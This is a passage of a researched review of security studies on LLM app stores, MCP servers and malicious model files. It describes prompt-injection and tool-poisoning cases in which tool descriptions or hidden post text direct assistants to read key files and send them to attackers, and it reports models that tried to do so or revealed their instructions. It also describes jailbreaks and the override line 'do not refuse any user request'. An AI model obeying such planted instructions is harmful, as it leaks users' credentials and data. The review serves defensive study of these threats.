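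The removals don't confirm that the apps were malicious, though. Only about 730 GPT Store apps were in the malicious intent category, so at least 900 of the removed apps must have been flagged for something else, such as a misleading description. OpenAI's rules also cover much more than attacks, and an app called "Personal Doctor" was removed for giving medical advice. The paper gives no removal figures for FlowGPT, where most of the flagged apps were.

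### Squatting and cloning

In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues searched nearly the same collection for imitations. Haoyu Wang is the last author of the paper, which they presented in the industry track of FSE 2025. A squatting app uses a popular app's name or a slight variation of it, such as "Canva Pro". A cloning app copies what another app does.

To find squatting apps, the team generated variations on the names of 1,000 popular GPT Store apps and looked for matches. Their tool extends one that Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used for phone apps in *Mobile App Squatting*, adding variations such as extra words and emojis. The team found 5,187 apps, most of which had the words of a popular name in a different order.

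However, many popular LLM apps have generic names that several developers could easily choose independently. The team counted 106 squatting apps for "Python" and 109 for "Essay writing assistant". After the team filtered out very common names, 654 popular apps and 2,871 squatting apps remained, a lower but more convincing count.

For cloning, the team looked for identical descriptions or instructions, and for instructions that were almost the same:

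similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text)

Two sets of instructions counted as a match if their similarity was above 0.95, which for 500-character instructions means fewer than 25 edits. To catch paraphrases, the team also compared embeddings from BERT, an older language model. This only partly addresses the problem, as the method worked only for short instructions and covered just 12,048 apps.

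The team found 13,325 cloning apps, many of them GPT Store apps with word-for-word identical descriptions. These aren't necessarily theft, because developers who publish many apps may well reuse their own descriptions. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found 19 developers who had each published more than 1,000 apps in the GPT Store, and one who had published 8,530. The best evidence of deliberate imitation is 227 apps that closely resembled others in name, description and instructions.

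The team then inspected a sample of each kind by hand. The results changed dramatically between the 2024 preprint and the published paper:

| | 2024 preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Squatting apps found | 3,509 | 5,187 |
| Cloning apps found | 9,575 | 13,325 |
| Malicious apps in squatting sample | 65 of 347 (18.7%) | 17 of 358 (4.7%) |
| Malicious apps in cloning sample | 18 of 370 (4.9%) | 68 of 370 (18.4%) |

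The two rates almost swapped. The change is far too large to be sampling error, and the published paper contains no explanation for it. The team may have moved apps from one category to the other. Without an explanation, neither version is good evidence about which kind of imitation is more dangerous.

"Malicious" is again a broad label. The abstract mentions phishing and malware, but the breakdown of the samples lists no malware and only one possible case of phishing, a cloning app that linked to an unknown website. Most of the malicious cloning apps produced sexual, violent or illegal content. On Google Play, by contrast, Hu and colleagues classed more than half of the squatting apps they found as malicious.

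Most squatting apps had few users, and only 171 had more than 1,000 conversations. The most popular app identified as a clone had 27.5 million conversations, but it could be an original, because the comparison doesn't establish which app copied which.

### An independent test of 199 popular apps

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, instead tested how apps behaved, which did not require seeing the apps' instructions. Their NDSS 2026 security conference paper covered the 50 most popular apps from each of four platforms, except one that was no longer available, for a total of 199. An LLM judged the replies and agreed with human volunteers in 94% of 300 sampled cases.

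| Platform | Apps tested | Did a malicious task when asked plainly | Did one after a jailbreak | Did tasks from at least 15 of 20 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 50 | 0 | 46 | 49 |
| Coze | 50 | 13 | 47 | 35 |
| AgentBuilder (Baidu) | 49 | 0 | 47 | 33 |
| Poe | 50 | 4 | 38 | 27 |

Coze had the worst result for plain requests, although Hou and colleagues had reported no malicious apps there. They had instructions for only 3% of Coze's apps, and the new result confirms that their failure to find malicious apps didn't show Coze was safe. It also suggests that more than 616 apps would help with an attack, because they tested only apps whose text looked suspicious.

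The last column measures a milder problem, similar to the prompt abuse in the HouYi study. For example, a recipe assistant that also writes code mainly costs its developer money. The jailbreak column also sets a low threshold for failure, since an app failed if a single jailbreak succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues made some progress on the question that Hou and colleagues set aside. They suspected that some of the 17 apps that complied with plain requests had instructions that weakened the model's safety training. They tested this by building their own apps, and found that a line such as "do not refuse any user request" could have that effect. They also tried adding explicit limits to an app's instructions. On AgentBuilder, the app then did only 3 of 21 unrelated kinds of task, down from 15. The same limits worked much less well with Claude 3 Haiku on Poe. An app's behavior therefore depends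 on both the developer's instructions and the underlying model, so stores can't judge an app from its instructions alone.

### The GPT Store in late 2026

The GPT Store supplied 84% of the apps in the survey, and OpenAI is now phasing out GPTs. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a help page from late October 2026, people with personal accounts can still use existing GPTs but can no longer create or publish them. OpenAI plans to retire GPTs for most business customers on the Enterprise plan on 11 December 2026. It wants creators to move to plugins, which combine instructions, reference files and connected apps.

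OpenAI has a newer directory of ChatGPT apps made by outside developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches app submissions and rolls out store in the new year* reported that apps go through a review before they appear there, and that they must suit general audiences and request only essential user information. Plugins also face some kind of check, since developers complained about rejected ones on OpenAI's forum in October 2026.

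Advance review should make it harder to publish an app like the authors' fake task manager, but it does less to protect users' data afterwards. OpenAI warns on its help page that it does not audit or control how outside services connected to GPTs use or store the data they receive.

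## Third-party code: MCP servers and model hubs

Actions in the GPT Store connect an app to outside services, but only within OpenAI's platform. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, does a similar job across products. A developer writes an MCP server once, and any AI application that supports the protocol can use it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have added support. Anyone can publish a server, so installing one carries much the same risk as installing a phone app from an unknown developer. It also adds a new risk, because the server's text goes into the model's input.

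### How a request travels through MCP

MCP has three parts. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients.

Suppose the travel planner from earlier is a host, and its user has added a hotel server:

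1. When the planner starts, its client asks the hotel server what it offers. The server returns a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
2. The user asks for a room in Lisbon for under 100 euros a night. The host sends the model this request along with its own instructions, the conversation so far and the tool lists from all connected servers.
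3. The model chooses a room search tool and fills in the city and the price.
4. The host normally asks the user to approve the call, although many users can switch on automatic approval. The client then passes the call to the server.
5. The server searches its database and returns the results. The host adds them to the model's input, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

Besides tools, which carry out operations, a server can offer resources and prompts. Resources are data for the model to read, such as a company's travel policy. Prompts are reusable templates, such as a standard way to ask for a weekend itinerary.

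Some servers run on the user's computer with the user's permissions, while others run remotely and communicate over the internet. Both kinds pass outsiders' text to the model, in tool descriptions that arrive before the user has asked for anything and in results that arrive after each call. The results are the route for the indirect prompt injection described earlier.

### The HUST group's catalogue of threats

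In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed the protocol and its risks. All four authors are at HUST; Xinyi Hou is the first author, and Haoyu Wang is the last and corresponding author. The first version, from March 2025, listed nine risks and divided a server's life into three phases. The October version lists 16 threats and has four phases (creation, deployment, operation and maintenance), each with four activities.

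| Category | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious developer | Lookalike server names, clashing tool names, preference manipulation, tool poisoning, rug pulls, cross-server shadowing, command injection | Rug pull: a news server returns real headlines at first, then starts hiding unfavourable ones |
| External attacker | Fake installers, indirect prompt injection | A comment on a public code repository tells the assistant to open a private one |
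| Malicious user | Credential theft, sandbox escape, tool chaining abuse, unauthorised access | Someone copies a password-like key from an unencrypted settings file |
| Security flaws | Outdated versions, privileges that survive an update, configuration drift | An automatic installer fetches an old version with a known flaw |

The survey presents these as four attacker types, although the last is a group of weaknesses that any attacker might use. It classifies threats by the phase in which they originate, so a tool description that a developer poisons during creation belongs under creation, even though it does its damage during operation. This makes the catalogue useful for working out how early someone could have stopped an attack.

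An attacker can publish a fake MCP server under a name nearly identical to that of a genuine one. In the survey's example, the genuine server is `github-mcp` and the fake is `mcp-github`. When a user asks an assistant to save code changes to GitHub, the assistant compares the two servers' names and descriptions and picks the fake. The fake server sends the user's GitHub access token to the attacker, then saves the changes as requested, so the user sees nothing wrong.

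This resembles the squatting apps in the GPT Store, except that software may choose the impostor without a person looking at the name. Hou and colleagues propose a shared authority to keep server names unique and signed manifests, which are files that cryptographically tie each name to a verified publisher. Hosts should also show who published each server and favour verified publishers. These measures would make impersonation harder, but a verified publisher could still be dishonest.

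**A tool's description can steer the model's choice.** The team gave an assistant three tools that all added two numbers correctly. Two had plain descriptions, while the third was described as the best and most reliable, trusted by experts, with an instruction to use it instead of the others. The assistant chose the third tool to add 5 and 1 and cited its description as the reason. An attacker could use such a description to attract calls to a tool that steals data, and a dishonest business could use one to win paid traffic from competitors.

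The survey recommends that platforms check descriptions for manipulative wording, label trusted servers and shuffle the order in which the model sees the tools. Shuffling removes any advantage from being listed first, but it does nothing about persuasive wording. Filters may miss such wording, because in experiments the survey cites, an algorithm evolved descriptions that remained persuasive without looking suspicious.

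Revoked privileges can survive an MCP server update. For example, a company might withdraw a former employee's access and update the server the same evening. If the server loads the new code without closing open connections or refreshing its list of valid credentials, the former employee's old token still works. MCP can make this familiar web problem worse because many servers keep connections open for a long time and share credentials across tools.

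Hou and colleagues propose revoking credentials immediately on every running copy of the server and making tokens expire when the server's version changes. They also suggest adding session expiry times and explicit revocation messages to the protocol. Their evidence is thinner here than for the other two threats. Instead of a worked MCP example, they describe a 2022 demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's Azure Active Directory, in which incomplete revocation let an attacker keep impersonating administrators.

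### What the demonstrations establish

The team built a test server for each kind of risk and connected it to its own host in an isolated environment. The results are better described as proofs of concept, though the paper calls them real-world case studies. Hou and colleagues explicitly leave success rates and comparisons between models to later work.

Some of the captions also overstate what the examples show. In the tool poisoning example, an addition tool's description contains instructions to read a key file and send it to an outside address. The model tried to do both, which is a real failure, but the file could not be read in the test and the sending was simulated, so no data leaked. In the example of tool chaining, where an assistant combines harmless tools into a harmful sequence, the user explicitly asks it to read a file of credentials, use them on a database and save the results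 in a public folder. This shows what a malicious user could do, but not that a model would assemble such a chain without being told to.

The taxonomy also doesn't show which of the 16 threats deserve most of a company's attention, because it lists them all regardless of how often attackers use them, if at all. The survey's one small measurement of quality was a random sample of 300 entries from the directory MCP.so, of which 30 had nothing to do with the protocol and another 18 were unfinished or unavailable. Counts of MCP servers, which reached 26,404 in the largest directory, therefore probably overstate how many are usable.

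### How common the weaknesses are

For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries in the summer of 2025. Four of these registries only list links, almost all to GitHub, and don't keep checking who owns the linked accounts. If a developer deletes or renames an account, an attacker may be able to register the old name and put a malicious server at the old address. Li and Gao found 516 listings open to this takeover, about 1% of the 52,539 in those four registries. They also found nine GitHub tokens that developers had accidentally published in setup examples, five of which still worked.

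Li and Gao then scanned servers from the four registries with a tool they had built, and found 833 with exploitable code flaws and 18 with suspicious descriptions. Eighteen is a small number given how much attention tool poisoning receives. The scanner may have missed subtle cases, but ordinary programming mistakes seem to have been far more common than planted instructions.

Attackers can also combine legitimate tools, without needing a malicious server. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Shuli Zhao, Qinsheng Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies such attacks. (These researchers are not the Zhao and Hou in Wang's group.) In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant for recent posts about a security conference. Hidden instructions in one post make the assistant read a local settings file containing access keys and email it to the attacker.

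The attack needs one tool that brings in outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. The team looked for all three among 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers:

- A language model read the tools' descriptions, and three human reviewers checked its answers. This left 5,666 potentially risky tools.
- The team ran these tools in a real host and checked the records of what they did.
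- It confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7%), spread across 370 servers (27.2%), that could perform at least one of the three steps.

Of the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, with some overlap. The 27.2% figure shows how easily users can assemble a dangerous combination by installing useful tools. It is not the share of malicious or defective servers, because a tool may have one of these capabilities by design, as a file reader does. The figure covers only servers that the team could launch with standard one-line commands.

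In July 2026, Padilla (2026) searched for servers already running on the public internet, which these two studies barely cover. *Exposed by Design* reports that 640 were confirmed and 414 tested, with 68 vulnerabilities verified by a manual check. One server passed search terms straight into a database command, which allowed SQL injection, the type of attack that inspired HouYi.

Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant an application limited access to an account. Some of these servers used fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all of them were open to anyone. The sample also leans towards insecure servers, because Padilla excluded those that rejected the initial connection for lack of credentials. In one of the four scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools that anyone could call without credentials, which is a more direct measure of open access.

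The same caution applies to the 687 tools that Padilla reports as letting strangers run commands on the server's computer. Padilla identified them largely from their names, descriptions and inputs, and sent only harmless test commands. Even if only a fraction of these tools work as advertised, their owners have a serious problem. Of the servers found in one scan, 41.6% were missing three days later. Many of the servers were probably experiments, which makes them less valuable targets but also makes it harder to warn anyone about them.

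These studies measure opportunities for attackers (abandoned names, flawed code, powerful tools and missing access controls), but none measures how often attackers succeed against MCP users.

### Who should fix the flaws

A list of attacks leaves open who should build each defence. The survey's proposed defence against lookalike names, for example, requires work by registries, hosts and whoever governs the naming system, and any of them could wait for the others to act. *MCP-DPT* (2026) instead classifies defences by where they belong, then examines which parts of the system existing defences cover.

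Researchers disagree about how much of the responsibility lies with the protocol. Zhao and colleagues blame its design. In their view, MCP fails to separate untrusted content from the decision to call a tool, and has no fine-grained way to limit what a tool may do during a task. Padilla sees a different structural problem. MCP's designers first had local servers in mind, where the operating system provides some protection. They added internet connections later, but the official setup tools still made an unprotected server the easiest kind to build. Padilla wants authentication to be on by default, so that developers have to switch it off deliberately.

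Li and Gao put more of the blame on hosts and registries. They found that when two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always called the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. Cursor already labelled each tool with its server's name but ignored the label when making the call, so fixing this requires no change to the protocol.

Differences between hosts also suggest that implementers could do much better. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports attack success rates from 0% in Claude Desktop to 100% in Cursor. But when Li and Gao tested Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4, poisoned descriptions succeeded in all five attempts for two of their three types of attack. Results also depend on the model. In Cursor, GPT-4o never revealed its instructions and conversation history in response to a poisoned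 description, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones resist injections much better.

Who should fix a flaw seems to depend on the flaw. Hosts can check that they are calling the tool the model chose, and ask for approval before private data leaves the computer. Registries can verify ownership. Safe defaults for authentication belong in the specification and the official development kits, because thousands of hobbyists won't each get authentication right. The Coalition for Secure AI's (2026) guidance, which covers almost 40 threats in 12 categories, similarly advises people who run MCP today and identifies places where the protocol may need to change.

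By September 2025, the MCP project had already launched a preview of an official registry, which Hou and colleagues say aims to provide verified listings. The specification has also replaced its original method for connecting to remote servers. But Padilla reports that OAuth was still optional in the specification in 2026, so the survey's claim that MCP has no standard framework for authentication is too strong. A feature called sampling lets a server request generated text from the host's model, which gives a malicious server another way to influence the model. The survey wrongly describes sampling as collecting data on how people use tools.

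### Code hidden in models and datasets

MCP servers are programs. Opening a downloaded model can also run a stranger's code, even though the model consists mostly of billions of numbers.

The cause is often pickle, a Python file format that developers have long used to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions. An attacker can add an instruction that opens a connection to their own computer. It runs as soon as the victim loads the file, so testing the model's answers would come too late. Datasets carried a similar risk when they came with a loading script, a small Python program that downloads and arranges the data, because loading the dataset also ran the script.

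*Models Are Codes* (2024) measured this problem on Hugging Face, the best-known public hub for models and datasets. Jian Zhao and Shenao Wang share first authorship, and Haoyu Wang is the last of nine authors. The team built MalHug, a detection pipeline that extracts loading scripts and the code embedded in model files. It then checks whether that code could pass sensitive data to a dangerous operation and looks for patterns typical of malware.

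The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group ran MalHug on its own systems. The pipeline found 91 malicious models and nine malicious loading scripts among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. Some gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer, while others stole login details or gathered information about the machine.

That is about one malicious model in 7,700 and one malicious script per 19,600 datasets. Someone who downloads a single popular model is therefore very unlikely to get a malicious one, but a company that automatically downloads thousands faces a more realistic risk. The true rates could be higher, because the count includes only what MalHug caught. It also doesn't measure how many people opened the malicious files.

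Wang's group studies accidental flaws in this software as well as deliberate poisoning. Internetware, a software engineering conference, lists two of his papers on the subject for 2026. One covers the structure of the LLM supply chain and its vulnerabilities, and the other covers the vulnerabilities' root causes and real-world impact.

Loading a model is safer than it was when the MalHug study came out. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and promotes safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers without executable code. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, the AI framework PyTorch has blocked arbitrary functions by default when loading a pickle file. Hugging Face's dataset library dropped support for loading scripts in July 2025. These protections don't help people who use older versions or switch them off, and some models still come with custom Python code that runs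 if the user agrees to trust it.
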